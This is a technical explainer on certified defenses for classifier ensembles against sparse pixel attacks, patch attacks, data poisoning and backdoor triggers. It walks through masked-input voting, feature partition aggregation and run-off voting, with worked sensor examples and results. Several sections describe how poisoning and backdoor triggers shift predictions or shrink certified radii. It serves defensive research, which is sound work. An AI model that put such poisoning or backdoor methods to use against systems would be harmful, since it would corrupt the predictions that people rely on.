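With the same kind of ensemble and no further knowledge of the base classifier, a defender can still prove more by assuming a weaker attacker. For example, a sticker on a stop sign changes many pixels, but all in one place. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* covers an attacker who can change every pixel inside one square patch of a given size, anywhere in the image.

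A 5 × 5 patch changes 25 pixels. On MNIST with k = 45, scattered masks would include at least one of them 78% of the time, so no certificate would be possible. The patch defense instead shows the classifier only one vertical band of adjacent columns. An image with w columns has w such bands, one starting at each column, and bands that run past the right edge continue from the left. A band s columns wide overlaps a patch q pixels wide in q + s − 1 of the w positions.

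For MNIST, with 28 columns, s = 2 and q = 5, the patch affects 6 of the 28 votes, or 21%. Each vote uses 56 pixels, compared with 45 in the scattered design. With scattered pixels, each vote could use only about seven to keep the affected share that low. Bands do better because the changed pixels are next to each other, so a band that contains one usually contains several, and fewer votes are affected. Square blocks work for the same reason, but columns gave better certificates in the tests.

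There are only 28 masks for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10, so the ensemble can use all of them and count the votes exactly. The guarantee against the patch is therefore certain, with no failure probability α. The patch can't change the prediction if the leading class is ahead by more than 2(q + s − 1) votes, or by exactly that many if the tie-breaking rule favors it.

Exact counts also allow the base classifier to abstain on a band. Many bands of an MNIST image are entirely black, and forced guesses on them may add votes for a wrong label. An abstention adds nothing to any rival's count under the runner-up rule, but under the one-half rule it counts against the leader as much as a vote for a rival. Allowing abstentions greatly improved the certificates on MNIST but hardly changed them on CIFAR-10, where every band shows part of a picture. Exact counting by itself raised certified accuracy on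 CIFAR-10 by about seven percentage points over a sampled version of the same defense. Part of that gain presumably comes from the runner-up rule, since the sampled version used the one-half rule.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* uses disjoint subsets to give a guarantee that holds with certainty, even when the changes are scattered rather than confined to a patch. It runs the classifier at most 100 times per ImageNet photograph.

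The band design is weak against scattered changes. On CIFAR-10 with bands four columns wide, a 5 × 5 patch touches 8 of the 32 votes, but four single pixels in well-separated columns touch 16. An ensemble that provably withstands a 5 × 5 patch might therefore fail against four scattered pixels.

Another way to weaken the attacker is to limit the size of each change. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* assumes that the attacker can alter only some parts of the input, each by a bounded amount. The defense can then add noise to the parts it selects instead of hiding them, which leaves the base classifier more information. The proof first subtracts the affected share from the leader's votes, as before, and then applies a second certificate for the noise to what remains.

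## What does it take to certify a prediction against a backdoor?

The certificates described so far treat the trained classifier as fixed, but a backdoor attacker has tampered with the training data too. The defender might therefore want to prove either that the trigger doesn't change the prediction of the classifier the factory actually has, or that the whole attack doesn't change the prediction the factory would have got from clean data.

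Write F(D, x) for the label that a system outputs after training on the table D and reading the new row x. Let D and x be the clean data, and let D′ and x′ be the versions the attacker leaves behind. A test-time certificate proves

F(D′, x′) = F(D′, x)

when x and x′ differ in at most r features. A joint certificate proves

F(D′, x′) = F(D, x)

when the attacker has changed at most r features in total, counting both the training rows and the new row.

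### What a test-time certificate does about a trigger

A test-time certificate holds for any fixed model, including a backdoored one. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that some triggers work like universal adversarial perturbations, which are single small changes that alter a model's predictions on many inputs. A model certified against small changes is therefore also robust to those triggers, but the certificate doesn't protect it against other kinds, such as a physical object in a photographed scene.

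Suppose the factory runs a masked-input ensemble with k = 2, and the classifier has learned to output "normal" whenever its input includes a vibration reading of 7.77. The pump fails, and the attacker sends the trigger. Nine of the 45 masked copies include the vibration reading, so the classifier votes "normal" on those. If it classifies the other 36 correctly, "faulty" wins by 36 to 9. That is more than the 32 votes needed to certify a prediction at r = 1, so the factory can prove that the vibration reading did not decide the outcome.

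But false training data can also change predictions for inputs that contain no trigger. In a linear classifier, each sensor has its own weight, and every prediction also uses one shared constant. False vibration readings in the old rows can shift that constant, which affects even the votes that don't use the vibration sensor. An ensemble trained on those rows might give a failing pump with ten genuine readings 40 votes for "normal". The certified radius would be 2, and the certificate would be true because no change to two readings in that row could alter the label, but an ensemble trained on clean data would have labeled the pump "faulty".

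When an attacker controls a sensor during training, a test-time certificate still limits what the trigger can do. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore go a little too far in calling such certificates moot.

Poisoned training data can also shrink the certified radii a model achieves at test time, even though the certificates remain valid. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an attack that adds slightly altered, correctly labeled examples to the training set so that the resulting model has small certified radii on one target class. The attack works against three training methods meant to produce large radii.

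In Wang and Jia's experiments with text classifiers, each vote uses about a fifth of the words, so even a unanimous vote on a long text can't be certified against more than three changed words. A trigger larger than the certificate allows can change the prediction. Wang and Jia report that BadNets, a standard backdoor attack, did so for a significant proportion of test texts when it could insert a relatively large number of words.

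### Why a certificate for the training data is not enough either

Other work certifies predictions only against changes to the training data. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) aims to prove that a model trained on poisoned images and one trained on clean images give the same test image the same label.

Some papers apply this kind of guarantee to backdoors. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) treats the trigger as already part of the test input, and its certificate covers only changes to the training examples. The certificate proves F(D′, x′) = F(D, x′), which means the poisoned rows did not change the label the system gives the triggered input. But a classifier trained on clean data might also mislabel that input. If 7.77 is a low vibration reading, for example, such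 a classifier might associate it with a healthy pump.

Combining a training certificate with a test-time certificate doesn't generally certify a prediction against a backdoor. The factory has only D′ and x′. From these it might prove that F(D′, x′) equals F(D′, x), and separately that it equals F(D, x′). Neither result involves F(D, x), the prediction with no attack. To connect them to F(D, x), the factory would need a training certificate for the clean row or a test-time certificate for the clean model, and it has neither. A joint certificate has to cover the changes to the training data and the row in a single argument.

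### Training a new classifier for each feature subset

The counting argument for masked inputs can be extended to training with one change. The function that casts each vote must include the training.

In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) do this for a defense that adds random noise. They treat learning a classifier and applying it to a test example as one function, whose input is the training set together with the test example. A certificate for changes to that input then covers both stages of a backdoor attack. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes this idea as a general way to adapt test-time defenses to poisoned data, and Rose and Oprea base their definition of robustness on this idea.

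Given a subset U of k features, the base function deletes all the other feature columns from the training table, trains a classifier on the remaining columns and the labels, and applies it to the same k features of the new row. The ensemble does this for every subset of size k and takes the majority vote.

Let the attacker own a set S of r columns, with the power to change every value in those columns, in all the training rows and in the new row. If U contains no column from S, the reduced training table is the same before and after the attack. So are the k values from the new row. The training therefore produces the same classifier, which receives the same input and casts the same vote. As before, C(d − r, k) of the C(d, k) subsets avoid S, so the attacker can influence at most a share Δ(r) of the votes:

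|p_y(D′, x′) − p_y(D, x)| ≤ Δ(r) for every label y

The only change from the masked-input case is what a vote means. The formula for Δ(r), the one-half rule and the runner-up rule stay the same.

For the pump with k = 2, the factory trains 45 classifiers, one for each pair of sensors. Hourly records for a year make 8,760 rows. An attacker who falsifies the vibration reading in all of them, and in the new row, affects only the nine classifiers that use that sensor. The other 36 give the same predictions as they would with clean data. If at least 32 of the 45 vote "faulty", the system would also have predicted "faulty" without the attack. The linear classifier's shared constant isn't a problem this time, because each of the 45 classifiers has its own constant and 36 of them don't use the vibration column.

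Hammoudeh and Lowd define r so that a sensor the attacker falsifies in both the training data and the new row counts once. If the attacker corrupts the vibration column during training and the temperature reading in the new row, r is 2. This count favors the defender when the attack stays in a few columns. An attacker who changes only one reading per row, but in different sensors, soon reaches r = 10, and no certificate is possible even though nine-tenths of the table is genuine.

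The argument works for any learning algorithm, including decision trees, but it requires each classifier to depend only on its own columns and the labels. Data cleaning can break this condition. If the factory deletes every row with an implausible reading, a false vibration value can remove rows from all 45 training tables. The labels must also be free of tampering. If training involves random steps, the factory can fix the random seed for each subset in advance, so the same table always yields the same classifier. Rose and Oprea allow for randomness by averaging the output over all the random choices the training might make, and the counting argument works for those averages too.

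### Why fixed subsets are easier to attack

With ten sensors, the factory can train all 45 classifiers. On MNIST with k = 45, there are far too many subsets to train a classifier for each, so a defender has to use a sample of them.

A masked-input ensemble also samples, but it can draw new masks for each query, after the attacker has chosen the input. Training new classifiers for every query would take too much computation. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained 10,000 small neural networks on noisy copies of 100 handwritten digits, then reused them for all 1,000 test images. They divided the failure rate α among the test images, which accounts for an unlucky draw but not for an attacker who knows what was drawn and chooses the attack to suit it.

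Suppose the factory trains only 15 of the 45 possible classifiers, on pairs of sensors chosen at random. Each sensor belongs to three pairs on average. By chance, the vibration sensor belongs to five and the temperature sensor to four, including one pair that contains both, and no other sensor belongs to more than three. On a new row, 11 of the 15 classifiers vote "faulty". An attacker who controls the vibration sensor could flip five votes, changing the result from 11 to 4 for "faulty" to 9 to 6 against it. Yet the original 11 votes are 73% of the total, which exceeds the 70% threshold that the one-half rule with Δ(1) = 0.20 sets for safety against one false sensor.

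For an ensemble of T fixed subsets, the certificate must use the worst-case share, which is the largest share of those subsets that any r features can touch. Using Δ(r) instead is a mistake, because Δ(r) describes the ensemble of all possible subsets and this ensemble contains only some of them.

This share is never below Δ(r). If an attacker picks r features at random, any given subset of size k contains at least one of them with probability Δ(r), so on average the attack touches a share Δ(r) of the T subsets. The worst-case choice of features touches at least as many subsets as the average choice. The two are equal only if every group of r features touches the same number of subsets, as happens when the ensemble includes every subset of size k.

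In exchange for a larger affected share, the defender can count all T votes exactly, with no sampling error.

### Finding or bounding the worst case

For two false sensors, the factory can check all 45 pairs of sensors and count how many of the 15 classifiers each pair touches. The worst pair touches eight, which could turn even a unanimous vote into a 7 to 8 loss, so this ensemble can't certify any prediction at r = 2, although the full set of 45 classifiers can.

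Checking every group quickly becomes impractical. Choosing the r features that touch the most subsets is a maximum-coverage problem, which is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) proves that finding the exact certified radius is also NP-hard for ensembles whose training sets share blocks of examples. The same holds when the classifiers share features.

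A greedy search, which repeatedly picks the feature that touches the most remaining subsets, can miss the attacker's best choice, so its result is not a safe upper limit. The defender can correct for this, but in most of the cases Hammoudeh and Lowd considered, the correction canceled the benefit of sharing blocks. They instead used an integer linear program, a standard way to describe such problems to an optimization solver. The solver often finds an optimal or nearly optimal answer in a few seconds. If it runs out of time, it generally still returns a limit that is guaranteed to be safe.

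The number of affected votes can also be bounded without a search. If the most common feature appears in m of the T subsets, then r features can appear in at most r × m subsets, so a prediction is safe if the leading label is ahead of every other label by more than 2rm votes. For the 15 pairs, m is 5, and the bound for two sensors is 10 of the 15 votes. Adding up the subset counts of the r most common features gives a slightly tighter bound, 5 + 4 = 9. The true worst case is 8, because one pair contains both sensors and the sum counts it twice. Both bounds are exact for a single feature.

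The next table applies the bound to MNIST images with k = 45. The counts for random subsets are typical values, so a particular draw may differ slightly.

| Subsets in the ensemble | Share that contains the most common pixel | Largest r for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random | about 14% | 3 |
| 1,000 random | about 8% | 6 |
| 10,000 random | about 6.5% | 7 |
| every pixel equally common | 5.7% | 8 |
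| all possible subsets, exact share | 5.7% | 11 |

With few classifiers, some pixel will appear much more often than average, and the bound has to be computed as if every attacked pixel were that common. Larger ensembles even out the counts but take longer to train. The defender can instead design the subsets so that every pixel appears equally often, which gives a bound of rk/d, the rough estimate given earlier for masked inputs. Disjoint subsets give the same bound and make the search unnecessary.

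In an appendix to their paper on sparse attacks, Hammoudeh and Lowd test a balanced design with overlap. They split the features into small blocks and give each block to the same number of classifiers. This design sometimes did slightly better than a random split into disjoint subsets, but often did worse than a carefully chosen disjoint split.

### Which votes can the attacker actually use?

An attacker gains nothing from touching a vote that already goes to the rival, but the simple bound counts every touched vote as a loss for the leading label. Suppose 12 of the factory's 15 classifiers vote "faulty" and 3 vote "normal", and two of the three "normal" votes come from classifiers that use the vibration sensor. The sensor touches five votes, but only the three "faulty" ones can switch to "normal". The worst outcome is 9 to 6, so the prediction is safe. The simple bound gives a worst case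 of 7 to 8.

With more than two labels, an attacker who controls a vote can narrow the leader's margin over a given rival by two if the vote was for the leader, by one if it was for a third label, and not at all if it was already for that rival. Hammoudeh and Lowd's certificate for the balanced design adds up these losses for each block and assumes that the attacker picks the r most damaging blocks. The calculation has to be repeated for every rival label because, when subsets overlap, the runner-up is not always the easiest label to move into first place. The positions of the votes may let the attacker narrow the leader's margin over another label by more.

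Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, compared such bounds with the accuracy measured under attack. Their forests repeatedly split the features at random into groups and train one decision tree on each group. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, they used 20 splits into five groups, giving 100 trees. Accuracy was 87.0% under attacks on two features found by brute-force search. Checking every combination of features for the largest number of affected trees proved an accuracy of at least 83.5%, and a quicker method, adding the largest counts for individual features, proved 82.0%. With 33 splits into three groups, both bounds fell to zero, although accuracy under attack was still 67%. Two features can affect two-thirds of the trees in that forest, which is too many for a proof based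 on counting.

These figures are for evasion attacks only, and part of the method does not carry over to backdoors. A decision tree may not test all of its features before assigning a label, so Calzavara and colleagues treat a tree as vulnerable to changes in a feature only if it tests that feature for the given input. This is valid when the tree is fixed. If the attacker can corrupt the training data, a tree that ignored the vibration sensor might have tested it first after training on different values. A joint certificate must therefore treat every classifier that had access to a feature in training as vulnerable to changes in it, whether or not the finished classifier uses it.

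### How can possibly poisoned data certify anything?

The factory has no clean copy of its table, so it trains on D′, reads x′ and counts the resulting votes. If the data are already corrupt, a certificate computed from them may seem worthless.

A certificate computed from the observed data is valid even if that data was tampered with, because the relation between the clean and the tampered data is symmetric. If D′ and x′ differ from D and x in at most r columns, then D and x differ from D′ and x′ in the same columns. The certificate covers every version of the data within r columns of the observed data, which includes the clean version if the attacker changed at most r columns. The prediction on the clean data must then be the same as the observed one. The factory doesn't need to know which columns are false or whether there was an attack.

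The counting argument already has this form, because it limits how much the vote shares can change in either direction. For fixed subsets, the worst-case share replaces Δ(r), and it depends only on how the features are divided, which the attacker can't change by falsifying data.

Defenses that count training examples rely on the same symmetry. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) measures an attack by the number of examples that are in only one of the two training sets, clean or poisoned. This number is the same whether we start from the clean set or the poisoned one. Deleting a false example from the poisoned set undoes its insertion into the clean set, so a certificate that covers both insertions and deletions works in either direction.

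If the attacker can only insert examples, the clean set is the observed set with some examples removed, so the defender has to certify the observed prediction against deletions. A proof that covers only further insertions would not include the clean set. Hammoudeh and Lowd's 2022 paper has a method for certifying against deletions, which retrains a model with every possible small group of examples left out and checks that the prediction stays the same.

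Symmetry does not guarantee that the attacker stayed within the limit r. Suppose that clean data would have given 23 votes for "faulty" and 22 for "normal", and that the attacker controls three of the ten sensors. Those three sensors appear in 24 of the 45 pairs. If the attacker flips 18 votes from "faulty" to "normal", the factory sees 40 votes for "normal" and computes a certified radius of 2. The certificate is correct, because it only rules out that an attack on one or two sensors changed the prediction. The factory cannot tell from the vote count that the attacker controlled three sensors, so it needs some other reason to believe that an attacker could not have controlled more than two.

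## How does giving each classifier its own features certify against poisoned data?

Hammoudeh and Lowd's defense, feature partition aggregation, splits the d features into T disjoint sets and trains one classifier on each set, using all the training rows and their labels. The label with the most votes wins. Because no two classifiers share a feature, each feature an attacker corrupts can affect only one vote. The defender therefore doesn't have to find or bound the worst group of features an attacker could pick, which is necessary when fixed feature subsets overlap.

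### Half the lead, rounded down

Suppose the attacker changes at most r features, in the training data, the new row or both. Because the feature sets don't overlap, at most r classifiers use a changed feature. If training is deterministic, every other classifier votes as it would have without the attack, as in the earlier proof for separate training. So at most r votes change, and each change narrows the leader's margin over a rival by at most two.

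The ensemble also needs a rule for ties. Hammoudeh and Lowd number the labels and let the lower number win. If c_y is the number of votes for label y, define

gap(y, y′) = c_y − c_y′ − (1 if y′ has the lower number, otherwise 0)

Label y ranks ahead of y′ exactly when this gap is zero or more. With y as the leading label and y′ as the runner-up, the certified radius is

r = ⌊gap(y, y′) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down.

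Suppose the factory also has a larger machine with 100 sensors and gives four of them to each of 25 classifiers. On a new row, 17 classifiers vote "worn bearing", 6 vote "leak" and 2 vote "normal". The radius is 5, because five changes could bring the count to 12 to 11, but a sixth could make it 11 to 12. If the votes were 17, 7 and 1, five changes could produce a tie at 12. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the radius would be 5 if that were "worn bearing" and 4 if it were "leak".

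Several false sensors that feed the same classifier can change only one vote in total. The 17 to 6 prediction therefore holds against any number of false sensors, as long as they belong to at most five of the 25 sets. A factory that knows four sensors share a cable can put them in one set, so that an attacker who takes over the cable controls only one vote.

### One radius for training and test data

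As before, a feature that the attacker changes in both the training data and the new row counts only once. The certificate already treats the vote of any classifier trained on false vibration readings as lost to the attacker, so a false vibration reading in the new row can't do more damage.

A radius of 5 covers false values anywhere in five columns, which is up to 43,800 values in a table of 8,760 rows, along with the same five readings in the new row. It also covers attacks that change only the new row (evasion) or only the table (poisoning).

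Hammoudeh and Lowd describe their method as the transpose of *Deep Partition Aggregation*, which splits the rows, rather than the columns, among the classifiers. The formula for the radius is the same, but in *Deep Partition Aggregation* r counts the rows that an attacker inserts or deletes. Neither method can replace the other. A sensor that reports false values in every row affects all the classifiers if they split the rows, and so does a trigger in the row being classified. An inserted row has a value in every column, so it affects all the classifiers if they split the columns.

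### An earlier forest with disjoint features

Calzavara and colleagues had already used disjoint features against evasion, in the forests described earlier. Each random split divides the features into 2b + 1 sets, with one tree per set, where b is the number of altered features the forest must withstand. An attacker who alters b features can affect at most b trees per split, so a majority of the forest is always unaffected.

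This property is weaker than a certificate, because the unaffected trees don't have to agree. With 25 sets, b is 12, but an attacker who controls 12 features could turn a 17 to 8 vote into 5 to 20 without changing the other 13 trees' votes. The certified radius of that prediction is only 4.

With a single split, the defender could calculate the radius from the votes in this way. Using several splits makes the forest more accurate, but each feature then feeds one tree per split, and the defender again has to work out which features reach the most trees. Finding a successful attack on such a forest is NP-complete. Calzavara and colleagues' exact check tries every combination of up to b features. For each feature, it tries only one value between each pair of neighboring thresholds in the trees, since all values in between have the same effect. To save work, they run the exact check only on inputs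 that the two counting bounds described earlier can't certify.

Hammoudeh and Lowd object that each forest targets a single radius, so a defender might need a different forest for each one. This is only partly fair, because Calzavara and colleagues also computed bounds for the same forest against attackers of different strengths. More importantly, the method handles only two labels and assumes clean training data. It also discards all the trees from a split if together they do no better than always guessing the most common label. An attacker who could falsify one column might therefore change whether the forest keeps the whole group of 2b + 1 trees.

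### A second round of voting

In the 17, 6 and 2 example, the two votes for "normal" have no effect on the radius. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) proposed a voting rule that uses such votes. They designed it for ensembles that split the rows, and Hammoudeh and Lowd apply it to ensembles that split the features. Each classifier must give every label a score, as neural networks do. The first round is an ordinary vote that selects the top two labels. In the second, every classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. The defender doesn't have to retrain anything.

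Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate the rule with four classifiers and three labels.

| Classifier | Score for label 0 | Score for label 1 | Score for label 2 | First-round vote | Second-round vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Label 0 has two votes in the first round. Labels 1 and 2 have one each, and label 1 takes second place because it has the lower number. Under plain voting the radius is 0, since an attacker who switches classifier 2 to label 1 makes label 1 the winner by 2 votes to 1. In the run-off, classifier 1 prefers label 0 to label 1, so label 0 wins the second round 3 to 1. The same attack now produces a 2 to 2 tie, which label 0 wins. No other single change makes label 0 lose either, so the radius is 1. This gain depends on the tie rule, because if label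 0 lost ties, the radius would be 0 under both systems.

An attack on the run-off can succeed in two ways. Call the winner w and the other finalist s.

The first way is for some label z to reach the second round and beat w there. Unless z is already the other finalist, it has to overtake s in the first round. It also has to overtake w in the second. The attack must meet both requirements, so it needs at least as many features as the harder one. The prediction therefore withstands

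r₁ = min over z ≠ w of max{ ⌊gap(s, z) / 2⌋, ⌊gap₂(w, z) / 2⌋ }

Here gap₂ compares the number of classifiers that score w above z with the number that score z above w, using the same tie rule. When z is s, the first term is zero. Rezaei and colleagues point out that, oddly, the attacker can benefit from taking votes away from the runner-up to get a third label into the second round.

The second way is to push w out of the top two, which requires two rivals to pass it in the first round. Moving a vote from w to one rival narrows the gap to that rival by two and the gap to the other by one. If the gaps are a and b, the number of changes that w can withstand is

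t(a, b) = 1 + min{ t(a − 2, b − 1), t(a − 1, b − 2) }

The recursion stops with t(a, b) = 0 when neither gap is larger than 1, except that t(1, 1) = 1. r₂ is the smallest value of t over all pairs of rivals, and the certified radius is the smaller of r₁ and r₂. In the four-classifier example, r₁ and r₂ are both 1.

A lemma in the paper's supplement has a different stopping condition, which ends the recursion as soon as the smaller of the two gaps is at most 1. This is too early, because only one rival is then about to pass w, and w would still reach the second round in second place. The lemma's version is therefore safe but gives radii that are too small. The condition above is correct, and it appears in the paper's main text and in Hammoudeh's doctoral thesis, *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023). For the 25 classifiers, the gaps are 11 and 15 if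 "worn bearing" wins ties, and the lemma's version gives a radius of 5. The correct recursion gives 9, because after nine changes "worn bearing" still has 8 votes and its rivals share 17, so they can't both have 9.

The value of r₁ depends on the classifiers' second choices. Suppose both "normal" classifiers prefer "worn bearing" to "leak", and all six "leak" classifiers prefer "worn bearing" to "normal". Then "worn bearing" wins the second round 19 to 6, and the radius is 6, compared with 5 under plain voting.

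The run-off can also lower the radius. Suppose instead that the six "leak" classifiers prefer "normal" to "worn bearing". An attacker who switches five votes from "worn bearing" to "normal" changes the first-round count to 12 for "worn bearing", 7 for "normal" and 6 for "leak". "Normal" reaches the second round, gains the six "leak" votes and wins 13 to 12. The radius is 4, one less than under plain voting.

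A classifier that chose neither finalist label may choose poorly between them. Rezaei and colleagues argue that choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among all labels, but they found a slight loss of accuracy on clean data.

With only two labels, the run-off repeats the first round and changes nothing. The same is true for numerical predictions, which Hammoudeh reduces to a two-label vote. The ensemble returns the median of its T predictions, and each prediction counts as a vote on whether the answer is above a given limit. Suppose 25 models predict how many days a bearing will last, and 20 of them predict more than 30. To bring the median down to 30 or less, an attacker needs 13 predictions at or below 30. Five already are, so the attacker must change eight, and the lower limit of 30 holds against seven false features. The defender can certify an upper limit in the same way,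 and the radius for the whole range is the smaller of the two radii.

### False labels

All T classifiers learn from the same labels, so a single false label could change every vote. The basic method assumes that the attacker can't alter the labels. In the factory, this assumption is reasonable if the engineer inspects the machine before labeling a row. It is less reasonable if the engineer relies on the sensor readings, because false readings could then lead to false labels.

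The supplement to Hammoudeh and Lowd's paper extends the method to false labels in two ways. Both assign each training row to one classifier. In the first, a classifier trains only on its own rows and its own columns, so a false label can change only one vote, just as a false feature can. The radius r is still half the gap, but it now counts changed features plus changed labels. But each classifier has very little training data. With 25 classifiers and 8,760 rows, each gets about 350 rows of four readings, or 1/625 of the table.

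In the second extension, each classifier trains on its columns from every row but uses the labels of only its own rows. It treats the other rows as unlabeled and learns from them with semi-supervised learning, a family of methods for training on partly labeled data. The extra feature values don't weaken the certificate, because it already allows for a column that is false in every row. The data and the semi-supervised method determine which version gives larger radii.

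The supplement assigns rows to classifiers using a function of each row's features and label. An attacker who falsified a single column might then move rows between all the classifiers and so change every vote. For the certificate to hold, the assignment must depend on something the attacker can't change, such as the row's position in the table.

### What the classifiers lose by not sharing features

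As noted earlier, this kind of ensemble allows an exact count of the votes and any type of base model, including decision trees.

The main loss is information about how features interact. Suppose high pressure is normal when the machine runs fast but is a sign of a blockage when it runs slowly. If pressure and speed belong to different sets, no classifier can learn this, and voting can't recover it. With 100 sensors in sets of four, only 150 of the 4,950 pairs of sensors are in the same set. In a masked-input ensemble with k = 4, every pair appears together in about one in 800 of the possible votes.

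A larger radius also requires more sets. To withstand r false features, a unanimous ensemble needs at least 2r classifiers, or 2r + 1 if ties go against the leading class. For the ten-sensor pump, a radius of 4 takes eight or nine sets, so most classifiers would have to diagnose the pump from a single reading. Each set also needs enough useful features. Calzavara and colleagues found that about 15 of the 30 features in their breast cancer data carried most of the information, which made it hard to divide the features well among 11 trees.

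Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend dividing the information as evenly as possible, since each wrong vote cancels a correct one, while keeping features together if they are most useful in combination. When nothing is known about the data, they suggest random sets of equal size. For images, they number the pixels row by row and assign them to the classifiers in turn. With 60 classifiers on MNIST, each gets 13 or 14 pixels. Each of a classifier's pixels is two rows below the previous one and four columns to the right, wrapping around at the edge. This gives every classifier a sparse sample of the whole image, including the center, where the most informative pixels often are, and avoids filling the sample with neighbors that look nearly the same. All other pixels in the classifier's input are set to black. They can't be confused with real black pixels, because each classifier's own pixels are always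 in the same places.

The defender can also choose among several ways of dividing the features by comparing them on validation data, which are labeled examples kept out of training. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that these data need not be clean. But if the attacker has tampered with them, the defender may choose a different division than they would have with clean data. The certificate then shows only that the prediction is the same as the chosen division would have given on clean data.

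### Overlap in a regular pattern

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduced the balanced overlapping design, mentioned earlier, as a way to split rows. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's version for features, the defender chooses a whole number φ, splits the features into φT blocks and trains φT classifiers on φ blocks each. The defender draws φ random offsets once, then assigns block l to the classifiers numbered l plus each offset, wrapping around to the first classifier after the last. As with disjoint sets, each classifier uses about 1/T of the features and each feature can affect 1/T of the votes.

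The radius can still be larger, because the votes that one feature can change may not all be for the leading class. For example, suppose a machine has twelve sensors and "worn bearing" loses all ties. With six disjoint pairs of sensors, "worn bearing" gets three votes and three other conditions get one each. One false sensor can switch a vote from "worn bearing" to another condition, creating a 2 to 2 tie that "worn bearing" loses, so the radius is 0.

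Now let φ = 2, with offsets 0 and 1. There are twelve classifiers, and each sensor feeds two neighboring ones. Suppose the votes split in the same proportions, 6, 2, 2 and 2, and every second classifier votes "worn bearing". A false sensor then reaches only one "worn bearing" vote and one other. In the worst case, "worn bearing" drops to 5 and a rival rises to 4, so the radius is 1. If the six "worn bearing" votes came from neighboring classifiers instead, one sensor could flip two of them, which would leave a 4 to 4 tie and a radius of 0 again.

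The certificate adds up the leader's losses block by block, as described earlier. Let v_y(l) be the number of votes for label y among the φ classifiers that use block l. If a false feature in that block sends all φ votes to a rival y′, the leader's margin over y′ shrinks by

φ + v_y(l) − v_y′(l)

The prediction withstands r false features if, for every rival y′, the r largest of these losses add up to no more than gap(y, y′). No loss is larger than 2φ, so the certificate is at least as good as with disjoint sets if the votes split in the same proportions. Wang and colleagues make the same point for rows.

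Adding up the losses can count a classifier twice if it uses two of the attacked blocks, so the true radius may be larger. But the sum is quick to compute, while the exact radius in general is not. The defender also has to train and run φ times as many classifiers, and there can be no more blocks than features. For images, the random offsets are another drawback because they scatter the pixels instead of spacing them evenly.

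## How large are the certified bounds in experiments, and what do they cost?

The size of a certified radius depends on how strongly the votes agree, which only experiments can show. In the main tests, from 2019 to 2023, the median certified radius was at most 16 pixels on images and 4 columns on tables. Larger radii came with lower accuracy on clean inputs.

### Masked inputs on three image collections

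Levine and Feizi trained a separate base classifier for each value of k. The table shows some of their results. The accuracy figures count abstentions as errors.

| Images | k | Share of the image visible | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 2.6% | 90.3% | 3 |
| MNIST | 45 | 5.7% | 96.7% | 8 |
| MNIST | 100 | 12.8% | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 2.4% | 68.4% | 6 |
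| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 7.3% | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 14.6% | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 1.0% | 52.8% | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.0% | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 4.0% | 62.5% | 11 |

As k increases, accuracy keeps rising, while the radius rises and then falls. CIFAR-10 has the smallest radii. Levine and Feizi suggest this is because its images are complex but only 32 pixels wide, so each pixel carries a lot of information about the label. One standard attack also needs to change fewer pixels to fool an undefended classifier on CIFAR-10 (5.9 on average) than on MNIST (8.5).

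Counting only correctly classified photographs raises the ImageNet median at k = 1,000 to 33 pixels, just below the ceiling of 34. By the same measure, the medians in the other two settings are 63 and 16 pixels, also close to their ceilings of 69 and 17. Levine and Feizi tested only 400 photographs, which leaves a sampling error of about five percentage points either way. The difference in accuracy between k = 1,000 and k = 2,000 is well within that range.

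### What an actual attack needed

Levine and Feizi tested the MNIST ensemble with k = 45 against the Pointwise attack, which needs no knowledge of the network's internals. Gradient-based attacks are hard to apply because each vote is only a label. The researchers ran the Pointwise attack ten times on each of 275 images and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The median was 31 pixels, while it was 9 for an undefended network and 22 for the best earlier defense in their comparison.

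The proven 8 pixels are therefore close to the number needed to break an undefended network in practice, but far fewer than this attack needed against the ensemble. Larger vote margins could close only a little of that gap, because no certified radius can exceed 11 when k = 45. The rest comes from the certificate's worst-case assumption about the base classifier, weaknesses in the attack, or both.

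### Hiding pixels compared with replacing them

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee et al., 2019) presented a similar defense at about the same time. It replaces pixels with random values instead of hiding them, so the classifier can't distinguish genuine pixels from random ones and its votes are less accurate. The median certified radius on MNIST was 4 pixels, compared with 8 for masking. On ImageNet it was one color channel of one pixel, compared with all the channels of 16 pixels for masking.

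Jia and colleagues compared the two methods again on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With one changed pixel, random replacement had a certified accuracy of 18.8% on CIFAR-10 and 33.8% on ImageNet. With five changed pixels, its certified accuracy fell to 0% and 7.0%, respectively. Masking stayed above 58% in all four cases. Part of this gap arises because Lee and colleagues' guarantee counts color channels, so certifying one pixel requires a radius of three.

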